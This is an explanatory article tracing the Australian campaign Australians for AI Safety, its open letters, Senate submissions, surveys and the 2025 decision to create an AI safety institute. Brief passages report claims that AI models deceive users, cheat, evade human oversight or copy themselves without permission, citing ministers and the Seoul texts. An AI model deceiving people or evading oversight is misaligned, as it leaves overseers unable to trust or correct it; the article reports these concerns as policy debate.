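# Australians for AI Safety and its open letters on catastrophic AI risk

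## The 2023 letter and the charity behind it

Australians for AI Safety is a campaign that collects signatures for open letters to the Australian government about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Its first letter went to the industry minister, Ed Husic, in July 2023. The signatories, who include AI researchers and members of the public, want the government to take seriously the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe. In later letters, they have also asked for a government body to test advanced AI models and for a dedicated AI law.

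Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of essential services. Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or that something permanently ruins its prospects, so a disaster that kills millions but leaves the survivors able to rebuild is catastrophic but not existential. In a 2026 lecture, Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, described extinction as "No survivors, no recovery, no second act", according to Michael West Media's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* (2026). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff test such models and advise on their risks, but it is not a regulator and cannot punish anyone. Weatherall (2026) reported in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* that Andrew Charlton,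 another assistant minister, called the institute Australia eventually set up "a national testing capability".

Australians for AI Safety is a campaign name and a website, not a membership body. Belonging to it means little more than signing its letters. *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, written by the organisers of its 2025 round, says that anyone can sign. Yanni Kyriacos, a community organiser who signed early, used the self-description "a signatory of Australians for AI Safety" in a draft letter to a politician.

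The letters are coordinated by Good Ancestors, a charity called Good Ancestors Policy in 2023. In *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a submission to the state parliament, the charity described itself as "dedicated to reducing existential risk and improving the long-term future of humanity". Its concerns include pandemics and other disasters, but in an appeal for donations on the funding website Manifund, it said about 80% of its effort goes to AI safety. It also said there that it chooses causes by looking for a chance of large impact, an angle from which it can contribute, and a "policy window", meaning conditions that make change possible.

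The charity, Good Ancestors Policy, is formally separate from the campaign, but the two overlap in practice. In *Safe and Responsible AI*, the charity wrote that it had "volunteered its support and expertise" to Australians for AI Safety. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, was also the coalition's spokesperson, gave radio interviews on the coalition's behalf and was the only press contact on its first release. Organisers from local AI safety groups and people from effective altruism also helped in 2023. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider existential risk a top priority.

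### The consultation and the letter

At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. The signatories included academics as well as executives from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to Information Age's *Does AI pose the same threat as nuclear war* (2023). Another open letter, in March, had called for a six-month pause in AI development.

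On 1 June the Australian government opened a consultation on AI rules and released two papers. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI* announced both, a discussion paper on governance and a report from the National Science and Technology Council on generative AI (systems that produce text and images). The discussion paper mainly looked for gaps in existing law. Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023), a law firm's summary, also highlighted a concern that Australians were slow to adopt AI. A commentator at the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2023), noted that the paper treated misinformation as a key issue, and joked about whether a company would be liable if its machine led to, "um, the extinction of humanity".

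The consultation was the campaigners' chance to influence policy, and the paper alarmed them. Bridget Loughhead, who had attended a forum on the subject in Melbourne, called it "honestly disappointing" that the government could publish 42 pages on AI and leave out the main thing people were talking about. Her remark comes from *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, the press release Australians for AI Safety issued with the letter. The letter appeared on 21 July, five days before the consultation was due to close, and Mulheron (2023) covered it that day for the radio programme The Wire.

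The signatories asked Husic to take AI safety seriously by recognising the catastrophic and existential risks from AI, addressing uncertain but catastrophic risks alongside known ones, working with other countries on international governance, and supporting research into AI safety. In the press release, the coalition specified that international agreements should take longer-term risks into account and that the research money should go to Australian universities.

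The letter was deliberately moderate in tone. The signatories told Husic, the industry minister, that Australia would only realise the economic potential of advanced AI if people made the systems ethical. Sadler insisted that they weren't alarmists and wanted AI safety to be "part of the mix, not ignored". Sadler was sharper about the government, saying that even the United Nations had recognised the potential for catastrophic or existential risk, "but the Australian Government won't". The evidence for the United Nations' view was a 12 June speech by its secretary-general, António Guterres. Guterres said that scientists and experts were declaring AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war and that the world must take their warnings seriously, but he stopped a little short of endorsing the warnings himself.

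The coalition's release didn't say how many people or groups had signed the letter, but described them as individuals and organisations "representing a cross-section of Australian AI expertise". By May 2025, a letter to Husic's successor had hundreds of signatories, according to Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025). In 2023, the coalition put forward the signatory Richard Dazeley, a professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning at Deakin University, whose main concern was transparency. Dazeley argued that regulation should require AI companies to be open, and that researchers need to do more to understand how new models work and what they can do, because releasing ever more advanced systems before anyone has the tools to analyse and monitor them is neither safe nor ethical. The need to build those tools is a practical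 reason for the request for research funding.

The coalition also noted that Singapore had set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop testing tools, the European Union had a centre that ran technical tests on algorithms, and others, including the United Kingdom, were proposing government labs with a safety focus. Australia had yet to propose one. In its own submission to the consultation, Good Ancestors asked for a national lab to assess models and build safe ones, which was not among the letter's four requests. The charity also went further than the letter by asking for more AI expertise inside government and a legal system that holds people accountable for harm their AI causes.

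The organisers also tried to increase the number of submissions. Good Ancestors ran workshops online and in several cities, including Brisbane and Perth. It explained the consultation process, supplied evidence and policy ideas, and helped people draft submissions in their own terms. About 50 people had attended by the day of the letter. From the feedback they had received, the organisers reported that roughly 75% of attendees put their chance of making a submission above 80%, and that about 70% thought they probably would not have made one without the workshop. These were stated intentions from people who had already chosen to attend. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources later counted over 500 submissions, a little more than a fifth of them from individuals. If three-quarters of the 50 attendees followed through, they would have supplied about a third of the individual submissions.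 That is an upper limit, and nobody has published how many did.

### The objection that extinction talk distracts

Many Australian researchers thought the whole emphasis was wrong. Tim Miller, then co-director of the University of Melbourne's Centre of AI and Digital Ethics, told Information Age that putting AI on the level of nuclear war and pandemics was "ridiculous". Miller was responding to the May statement, before the coalition's letter existed.

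Miller gave several independent reasons. Miller called an AI agent that develops its own goals, takes control of physical resources and decides to destroy humanity "speculative" compared with pandemics, which happen, and nuclear weapons, which countries have ready to launch. The most powerful AI that anyone knew how to build in 2023 predicted sequences of words. Miller also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm that existing systems do, mostly to poor people and people of colour, and suspected that companies were advertising their product by describing it as smart enough to outwit everyone. Critics could already point to other dangers. In 2021 the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, with the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, had warned that language models could entrench bias against groups of people and spread misinformation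 to unsuspecting users.

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University who had signed the May statement, replied with a different argument. Goldstein thought AI differed from the other threats because nobody regulated it, whereas no government would let private companies develop nuclear weapons or super viruses for profit without oversight. Goldstein wanted regulators to watch for "dangerous capabilities", such as the ability to hack computers, deceive users, change people's beliefs or make complex plans. One can accept that proposal without settling how likely extinction is, because each of those abilities would do damage well short of it.

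The coalition's answer was its second request, that the government address uncertain catastrophic risks *alongside* known ones. Good Ancestors expanded on this in its submission, which treated the risks as a range, from misinformation and biased algorithms, through worse versions of present harms such as personalised scams and deepfakes, to the misuse of new capabilities and "rogue AIs".

This answers Miller's point about attention where a single measure serves both purposes. A duty to test a model before release and disclose the results, for example, could reveal bias as well as an ability to hack. The answer is weaker where resources are scarce, such as research funding or a minister's time, because neither the letter's four requests nor the charity's five points included a rule for dividing them. The charge of commercial motive is weak against university researchers and volunteers, though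 a sceptic could fairly reply that a charity founded to reduce existential risk has commitments of its own. The description of AI as a mere word predictor has become harder to defend. By July 2026 Charlton, speaking for the same Labor government, told an audience in Sydney that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", as Weatherall reported. That doesn't show that extinction is likely, but it makes the step from word prediction to unwanted goals look much less speculative than it did in 2023.

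### What the government said and did

Husic's public statements in 2023 were closer to Miller's position than to the coalition's. In the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*, from 1 June, Koch read out the extinction statement and asked what regulation Australia needed. Husic did not mention extinction in his answers. He spoke of a public concern that the technology was "getting ahead of itself", and when Koch pressed him for the risk, he named Robodebt, an illegal government scheme in which a simple algorithm with too little human checking greatly harmed welfare recipients. In *Politics with Michelle Grattan*, he emphasised the benefits to health and the economy and singled out deepfakes as a genuine concern.

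The coalition claimed that Husic had gone further and dismissed catastrophic and existential harm as "darkly negative", but did not say where or when. Mulheron repeated the phrase on The Wire, relying on the coalition's spokesperson. It does not appear in the transcript of the interview with Koch, or in the industry department's *Interview with Kirsten Aiken, ABC's The Business*, from later in June, where Husic said he had tried to "not be an evangelist and not catastrophise". Husic may well have used the phrase, but the attribution comes from the coalition that was complaining about it. What he left out of his answer to Koch is better evidence for the complaint.

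In November 2023 Husic and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Australia signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration with the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States and China. One of the people involved in the July letter had predicted that Australia, on its course at the time, was all but certain to be a sceptical voice in any international negotiation, but it was not one on the declaration. In the industry department's *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, Lane put it to Husic that he had just signed a text about the potential for "serious, even catastrophic harm", deliberate or unintentional, and that it contained no policy goals. Husic called the summit a "seismic shift" in thinking about technology. He also said he thought the real worry was that AI-generated misinformation might take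 over, rather than robots.

Marles said slightly more about the long-term question. The Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, AI Safety Summit, London* (2023) records a joint appearance on 3 November at which he said it was important to think about existential risks early in the technology's development. He then turned to the short-term risks that were "focusing people's attention", such as breaches of privacy. Husic then recalled people in the Australian consultations asking him where the handbrake was if the technology began to work against human interests. Their worry was much like the coalition's, but Husic moved on at once to biased data and jobs.

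The summit also had practical results. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. The industry department's *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit* said that Australia would share expertise with the British institute, whose researchers and engineers would evaluate models that leading companies were developing. Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO, would represent Australia on the panel overseeing a new annual report on the science of frontier AI. When Lane asked why Australia was taking so long to act at home, Husic pointed to a responsible AI network CSIRO had set up. He did not offer an Australian institute, and Australia did not sign a text about creating or expanding such institutes until the Seoul Declaration in May 2024.

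The Australian Government formally replied to the consultation on 17 January 2024 in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, which promised an expert body to help develop further "guardrails" for AI. Husic gave more detail that day in the industry department's *Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* (2024). Industry would help write a voluntary safety standard, and the government would consider voluntary labels and watermarks for AI-generated material. Companies that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings would face mandatory guardrails, which could include testing before and after release, transparency about a model's design and purpose, and accountability when it behaves in ways its makers did not intend.

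Dazeley could have recognised much of that. But Husic left it to the experts to decide what counted as high risk, and his own examples were driverless cars, software that decides whom to hire or fire, and the British Post Office scandal. His biggest concern about generative AI was again "not that robots take over but that disinformation does". InDaily Queensland's *Government plans for 'disinformation deluge' when artificial intelligence hits stride* (2024) opened with the same contrast.

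The government met some of the letter's requests more fully than others. It did best on international cooperation. Australia signed the Bletchley declaration, joined the scientific panel, and in the minister's January release, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published, promised to keep working with other countries. The government only partly met the request for recognition, because the declaration used the word "catastrophic" but the responsible minister kept avoiding the idea. The request to address catastrophic risks alongside known ones remained unresolved. Mandatory testing could do this, but only if the government's definition of high risk covered the general capabilities of frontier models as well as cars and hiring software. The government did worst on research. Its seat on a panel and promise to share knowledge with London cost little, and the new money that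 Husic mentioned in January was for centres to help smaller businesses adopt AI.

There is little reason to credit the letter with any of this. The British government convened the summit, and the interim response was a single reply to more than 500 submissions. Husic seems never to have replied publicly to the letter.

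## The 2024 submission and the promise made in Seoul

The 2023 letter asked the government to recognise a danger from AI. By the middle of 2024, the coalition wanted it to set up an institution. In the draft letter to a politician, Kyriacos put the demand more loosely, as "an AI Commission (or similar body)". The coalition settled on an AI safety institute like the British and American ones.

An institute could do much of what the letter had asked for, and the narrower demand suited a campaign because it's easier to check whether an institute exists than whether a minister takes a risk seriously. A government can also agree to test AI models without agreeing that they might wipe out humanity.

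### The clause on safety institutes

On 21 May 2024, at the summit that followed Bletchley, the leaders of Australia, nine other countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). In the fourth clause, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts of the participants" to "create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions", including supervisory bodies. They also undertake to "strive to promote cooperation on safety research" by building networks between these organisations.

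The coalition treated this as a promise. Its August 2024 press release, *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, said that the participants had "committed to" create or expand institutes. The coalition made stronger claims in 2025. *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* said that Australia had committed to creating an institute, and the coalition's May release to the new ministers said that Husic had personally promised one.

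The text doesn't support the coalition's word "committed". The leaders backed efforts that were already under way, which doesn't oblige a country without one to begin. The coalition's quotation also ends just before the clause lists alternatives to an institute, and a government with only a research programme would still fit the clause. In a separate statement the next day, the ministers of 27 countries and the European Union also allowed for alternatives, planning to share test data through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions".

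The coalition could fairly say that Australia had joined the Seoul statements with little to contribute, a weaker complaint than saying it had broken a promise. The statements make little sense unless each participant has a body that can work on the safety of advanced models and has results to share. Australia had the National AI Centre, but its main job was to help businesses adopt AI.

In Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, Sadler also claimed that Australia was the only signatory "that has yet to meet its commitments". In August 2024 the coalition had named six participants that had moved to create institutes: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. France, Germany and Italy had also joined the declaration but weren't on that list. Sadler's claim could be true by 2025 only if all three had created institutes within months,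 or if a European Union body counted for them.

The Seoul texts gave more support to the coalition's older request, for recognition of the risks. Ministers, including Australia's, acknowledged that frontier models could pose severe risks if they helped people make chemical or biological weapons, or if they evaded human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. These statements were much closer to the 2023 letter than any of Husic's remarks about robots.

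### The submission and the August hearing

The Australian Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. More than 40 people signed the coalition's joint submission to the committee. The coalition called them Australian AI experts, but its press release did not name them.

The signatories asked for an AI safety institute for two reasons. They wrote that Australia had "yet to position itself to learn from and contribute to growing global efforts" and would have to take part in those efforts to get the economic and social benefits of AI. They also argued that people too often learn lessons only after something goes wrong, and that learning this way would be too dangerous with systems that might match or surpass human abilities. The second argument depends on the claims that an early failure might be too large to recover from and that testers would catch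 the warning signs first, neither of which the signatories could show.

Good Ancestors made its own, more detailed submission. According to the charity's *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, the submission mostly covered how to set up an institute that would evaluate advanced systems, drive research on frontier safety and work with counterparts abroad. Good Ancestors also wanted biosecurity rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA.

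Hunter Jay, a software engineer who co-founded a fruit-picking robotics company, sent the committee a letter in May asking for a more powerful institute. *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk* warned that on current trends AI "could kill literally everybody on earth" before the senators campaigned for re-election in 2031. Jay wanted the institute to work internationally to prevent the release of models that failed its assessments. The coalition's institute would only test and advise, and part of the reason its proposal was easier to accept was that it would stop so little on its own.

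Sadler testified on 16 August, as did Soroush Pour, the chief executive of a start-up called Harmony Intelligence. Sadler's main point was that promoting AI adoption conflicts with working on safety. He called the National AI Centre a great institute for promoting adoption, but told the senators "you can see why they have that competing requirement with safety". He wanted a separate body on the British model to concentrate on the risks of the next generation of frontier models. Pour said those models "could pose grave risks to public safety" and that the outcome could be catastrophic if the government did not work to remove the risks.

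David Pocock, an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory, took up the idea. He was concerned that Husic kept creating temporary advisory bodies instead of a lasting institute. After hearing what Canada and the United Kingdom spent on theirs, Pocock said, "That seems very doable to me". The Australian Senate committee's full report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), records that the 2024–25 budget already provided $39.9 million over five years for AI policy and capability, including a permanent advisory body to succeed the temporary expert group. This partly answered Pocock's concern, but the report does not list testing frontier models among the new body's tasks.

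Microsoft also supported an institute. Lee Hickin, the company's AI technology and policy lead for Asia, told the committee that there was "not just a need, but a value" in having Australia represented among the new institutes, and that the country had world-leading researchers. His support helped a campaign that critics could dismiss as alarmist. A large technology company also had little to lose by taking this position, since an institute without enforcement powers might develop tests that companies would otherwise have to develop themselves. But on binding law, the committee heard arguments for adapting existing laws instead of passing a broad new one, particularly from the big companies that build general-purpose models.

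### Trust and exports

The coalition based its case to the committee as much on economics as on danger. Sadler argued that the government "will fail to achieve its economic ambitions from AI" unless it satisfied Australians that it was working to make AI safe. The government had said in its 2023 discussion paper that low public trust was one reason Australians were slow to adopt AI, and the coalition cited a Lowy Institute poll in which more than half of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

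Simon Bush, who ran the Australian Information Industry Association, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. AAP's *AI race being lost in climate of fear, inquiry told* reported that Bush told another hearing that Australia ranked second-last in the world for deploying AI and that its people were among the most worried about it. His association blamed talk about risks for a climate of fear. The two sides disagreed about whether people distrust AI because they hear too much about its dangers or because they see nobody dealing with them, and neither gave the committee a good test of this. An institute might raise trust by publishing reassuring results, but an honest one would sometimes publish alarming results, which could lower it.

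The other economic argument concerned AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems are safe. The coalition cited a forecast that this industry could be worth US$276 billion worldwide by the end of the decade, and Pour told the senators that an institute would help create "a powerful new export industry". A global forecast is little evidence of what Australian firms would earn. Pour also had a direct interest, because his company, Harmony Intelligence, tested frontier models for AI labs and governments and would have been an obvious candidate for an institute's contracts. The coalition's release described this work openly, and the work gave Pour knowledge that few other witnesses had, but his view of how much the government should spend on AI testing still needs some discounting.

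### The University of Queensland survey

As evidence of public support, the coalition relied on a survey by three researchers at the University of Queensland. *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) reports responses from a nationally representative sample of 1,141 Australians, collected in January and February 2024. The main finding was that 80% agreed with a statement that, in the researchers' summary, preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI "should be a global priority on par with pandemics and nuclear war". This wording is nearly the same as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which referred to extinction rather than catastrophe.

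With a sample of that size, chance would move the figure by only two or three points. The wording is a bigger concern, because people tend to agree with statements put to them and can call something a priority without giving up anything else. The ranking of aims for government is better evidence because respondents had to choose. They ranked preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" first, ahead of bringing its benefits to everyone. The coalition reported this as what "most respondents said", which doesn't follow, because an aim can rank first without a majority choosing it.

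The respondents also wanted more than the coalition was asking for. Eighty-six per cent favoured a new government body for AI regulation and governance, similar to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines. Two-thirds would have supported a six-month pause in AI development. In its own submission, Good Ancestors highlighted that compulsory audits before a model's release were the second most popular priority.

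The researchers' article mentions no tie to the coalition, but they shared much of its programme. In the article they urged the government to set up a regulator and an AI safety lab able to audit the most advanced systems, and Good Ancestors listed the survey among the resources for its submission. The researchers' views don't make the sample less representative, but they could have influenced which questions the survey included.

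### Guardrails, and three answers from the committee

In early September 2024 the government released two documents in the same week, as the Lowy Institute noted. One was the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which Husic had promised in January and which the National AI Centre developed to guide organisations that use AI.

The other was a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails. The industry department turned Husic's January outline of testing, transparency and accountability into ten proposed duties. The government could impose them in one of three ways:

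- adapt existing laws, one area at a time
- pass a framework law and amend existing laws to match
- pass a new AI Act covering the whole economy

The department listed catastrophic harm, for example from AI used as a weapon, among its reasons for preventive rules. The coalition had wanted this recognition since 2023, but from the minister. In the paper, the department also asked whether the definition of high risk, which Husic had left open in January, should cover general-purpose models.

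The committee's majority, under its Labor chair, Tony Sheldon, answered yes in November. Its first recommendation was the third option, a dedicated AI Act. The majority thought that patching existing laws would leave gaps and inconsistencies, and accepted some risk of duplication to avoid them. It wanted the Act to define high risk by general principles and an open-ended list of examples that included general-purpose models. The senators wanted these models on the list mainly because they were angry about secrecy, market power and the use of copyrighted and personal data, and about how Amazon, Meta and Google had dodged their questions. Catastrophic risk had little to do with it, though elsewhere the report called preventing the use of AI for catastrophic purposes "a key consideration" for regulation.

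The Australian Senate's *Final report* (2024) lists 13 recommendations, on subjects from copyright to data centres, but none is for an AI safety institute. The full report mentions the proposal in one sentence, which says that several participants supported an oversight body "such as an AI safety institute" and cites the coalition's submission in a footnote. The Australian Government (2026) did not reply to the committee until April of that year.

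In their *Dissenting report*, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, the senators from the Liberal and National side, wanted an AI Act only as a "last resort", to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They argued that such an Act would inevitably hurt private-sector productivity when productivity growth was already close to zero, and cited industry groups that warned of red tape. They also thought a list of high-risk uses would be unnecessary if the principles were good enough, and opposed classing as high risk every use of AI that affects people's rights at work.

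Although they opposed a general AI law, Senators McGrath and Reynolds called AI an unprecedented threat to cyber security and national security, and the government's "complete inaction" a disgrace. This was unfair, because the government had just published a standard and a detailed proposal, although neither was binding yet. Demanding faster action while opposing a general AI law is consistent only if one says which existing laws to amend, and the senators did not do this for frontier models.

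Only Pocock took up the coalition's main request, an AI safety institute. Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, supported all the majority's recommendations and added his own, including that the government introduce guardrail legislation in the next sitting period and "fund a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget". He quoted Sadler's testimony in support. The following March, the coalition complained that "neither major party took a position" on the institute, in a release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*. This matches the committee's papers, in which the Labor senators left the institute out of their recommendations and McGrath and Reynolds responded only to the majority's recommendations.

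## The 2025 election letter and the decision to create an institute

The coalition's next letter asked whichever party won the federal election due by May 2025 to create an AI safety institute and pass an Australian AI Act. It opened for signatures on 24 March. *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a release Australians for AI Safety put out in the last week of the campaign, describes the proposed institute as a "well-funded, independent body". The Act would put mandatory guardrails and clear legal liability on anyone who develops or deploys high-risk or general-purpose AI.

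The organisers kept the list short because they wanted requests that a government could realistically grant. An institute was cheap. The charity Good Ancestors proposed spending $8–50 million a year on one in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025), written for the Treasury in January. Persuading the government to pass an AI Act was harder. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) explained that an American trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta had complained to President Donald Trump about Australia's proposed rules for high-risk models. An Act, probably unlike an institute, might therefore have become a grievance in a trade dispute.

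The timing was also deliberate. Forecasts gave roughly a 40% chance that neither side would win a majority. Independents and small parties could then have demanded the two policies in return for their support. Labor won a clear majority in the lower house, so they did not have that opportunity.

More than 200 people had signed the letter by 7 April, according to Australians for AI Safety's *The $600 Billion Question* (2025). In May the coalition gave the number only as "hundreds". Both counts combine experts, public figures and concerned citizens, so they don't show how many Australian AI researchers agreed with the letter.

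The signatories had different interests. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, worried that Australia would have little say over systems that increasingly affected it. Paul Salmon, who studies how people and complex technical systems work together, thought the opportunity to make AI safe was disappearing fast. Dazeley, who had also signed in 2023, wanted the public to keep an educated scepticism about AI. Terry Flew, a media scholar at the University of Sydney, argued that people who don't trust AI will be reluctant to use it. Pour, whose company stood to gain from any new demand for testing, compared AI to nuclear technology, which nobody would handle without mandatory safeguards.

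### Trust and the comparison with flying

The signatories compared AI safety to aviation safety. The coalition argued that strict rules had allowed airlines to flourish, and that Australians were hesitant about AI because nothing similar assured them it was safe.

The coalition had fresh evidence of distrust from a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, in which only a third of Australians trusted AI systems, half had experienced or seen harm from AI, and 78% wanted stronger regulation. But distrust doesn't seem to keep people from using AI. In *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, industry minister Tim Ayres said in November that Australians were "big adopters" of AI despite their apprehension. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) ranks Australia third in the world, adjusted for population, in the use of Anthropic's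 model Claude. The coalition's argument is stronger for businesses. The department noted that firms are often unsure who is liable when they adopt AI, and an AI Act could settle that.

Another weakness of the comparison with aviation is that air safety authorities learned much of what they know by investigating crashes. The coalition had argued in its 2024 submission that learning from failures would be too dangerous with advanced AI. Aviation is a good precedent for independent testing and clear duties, but it is a poor precedent for preventing a disaster that has never happened.

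Michael Noetel, a University of Queensland psychologist who co-wrote the 2024 survey, reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) that 94% of 933 Australians in a new survey expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying. He estimated that AI was at least 4,000 times riskier than flying.

Noetel used a one-in-30-million risk of death per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. The article cites forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Noetel compared the AI risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day. With about 330 people on each plane, that is roughly 600,000 deaths a year, about 4,000 times the figure for flying.

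The article doesn't give the death toll it assumes for a catastrophe, but it can be worked out from the annual figure, which is the chance of a catastrophe times the number of people it would kill, divided by the roughly 75 years until 2100. With a 2% chance and a world of eight billion people, the result is 600,000 deaths a year if the average catastrophe kills about 28% of humanity. That would be the average if four catastrophes in five killed a tenth of humanity and the fifth killed everyone. AI would be about 1,400 times as dangerous as flying if every catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, and about 14,000 times if every one killed everybody. With the same 28% average, a 12% chance of catastrophe gives a multiple of about 24,000, not far from the 30,000 that Noetel attributes to AI experts.

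The image of daily crashes is misleading because it spreads a single possible disaster evenly over 75 years, most of which would probably have no deaths of this kind. The figure of five planes a day also covers deaths worldwide. Australia's share, by population, would be about six planes a year.

The comparison therefore depends on the 2%, which is a judgement, not a measured rate. No AI catastrophe of this size has happened, and forecasters' track records come from questions that resolve within a few years, so they are weak evidence of how well forecasters can predict events up to 2100. But even if the forecasters' lowest figure were a hundred times too high, AI would still be 40 times riskier than flying. The two risks would be equal only if the chance of catastrophe this century were about one in 200,000, and it's hard to see how anyone could be confident that it is that low.

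In the same survey, 80% of respondents said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. This suggests that many Australians would make real sacrifices for safety, although the delay was hypothetical and respondents gave up nothing by supporting it.

### The scorecard and the town hall

Alongside the letter, the coalition launched an online scorecard showing where parties and candidates stood on its two policies. Voters could look up their electorate and use the site to email candidates who had not stated a position. The coalition published the main parties' replies with experts' evaluations, and updated the ratings until late April.

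The Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia and Trumpet of Patriots, a right-wing party backed by the mining magnate Clive Palmer, received full marks for supporting both policies. Pocock and other independents also endorsed them. The Libertarian Party generally opposed them as "government schemes". Labor and the Liberal and National parties each got a question mark.

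Labor's question mark is a little surprising, since its minister had proposed mandatory guardrails seven months earlier. The Liberal and National parties did reply, accusing the government of having "completely failed to take decisive action", but took no clear position on an institute or an Act. Taylor Hawkins, of the advocacy group Foundations for Tomorrow, called this "policrastination".

Tens of thousands of Australians used the scorecard, by the coalition's count. The coalition thought this showed AI safety was becoming a national issue. That is a generous reading, because looking up a candidate doesn't mean AI changed anyone's vote. It was also much easier for a small party to endorse both policies than for a party that might have to fund them and defend them to the US government.

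The coalition scheduled an online town hall for 9 April, where the public could question a panel of experts. *Australia's AI Crossroads* (2025), the event's announcement, lists the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall; the AI safety researcher Liam Carroll; Jess Graham, who had worked on the 2024 survey; and Jisoo Kim, a co-founder of the firm Clear AI who had once advised the Liberal prime minister Scott Morrison on digital media. The organisers said they also wanted views that differed from the letter's. David Shoebridge, the Greens' AI spokesperson, agreed to attend, and the coalition also invited Husic and the Liberals' Sussan Ley.

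Kim made the business case for an AI Act by comparing AI to cars. Buyers trust that a car has passed safety checks and aren't expected to crash-test it themselves. The coalition was less careful with its economic case. It advertised the town hall with a "$600 billion" benefit from AI, the top of a range that starts at $45 billion a year in the charity's own budget submission. That range is also for the value of all AI adoption, and an institute could account for only a small part of it.

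### A new minister and a divided party

Labor replaced Husic after the election. The coalition delivered the letter to Ayres on 14 May, his first day as industry minister, and sent it to Charlton, the new assistant minister for technology. In Australians for AI Safety's release, the coalition asked them to "pick up the pace" where Husic had been slow, and presented both demands as ways to help Treasurer Jim Chalmers with his productivity agenda.

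Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper* goes well beyond the letter. It recommends recruiting leading Australian researchers from overseas to the government's expert panel, adding specific guidance on advanced AI to the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, investing in computing infrastructure, and bidding to host an international AI safety summit. It also proposes a global treaty that could cap AI capability, so that nobody builds systems that dramatically exceed human abilities. Such a treaty would stop some AI development altogether, which neither an institute nor the proposed guardrails would do, so a minister could support everything in the letter and still reject the treaty.

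Over the following months the government moved away from an AI Act. In August the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. The commission estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over a decade and wanted AI-specific regulation only as a last resort. Ayres favoured a "lighter touch", while Husic, by then a backbencher, argued for a comprehensive law.

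Good Ancestors tried to influence this argument with a study of existing law. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that 64 experts from universities, law firms and AI labs assessed five threats from general-purpose AI. Most found current measures inadequate against all five, and 86% found them inadequate against the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The experts' top priority was AI that gives people dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. Forty-two per cent rated this threat "catastrophic", which in the study meant more than 1,000 Australian deaths or $20 billion in damage a year without effective regulation.

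The panel was not a random sample, and Sadler, the study's lead author, was campaigning for the Act that the study recommended. The study's most useful point doesn't depend on the percentages. Sadler accepted that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator AI in aircraft, but argued that nobody was responsible for the general-purpose models underlying such systems.

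### The announcement of the institute

The government granted the coalition's first demand on 25 November 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton promised a body that would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information across government, advise on changes to the law and publish research. Ayres told reporters that the institute would test and monitor models, operate within his department and start early in 2026.

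Charlton said the government had committed in Seoul to creating an institute and was now delivering on that commitment. Australians for AI Safety had read the Seoul Declaration the same way, though this reading is stronger than the text supports. The group had spent a year accusing the government of breaking a promise to create an institute.

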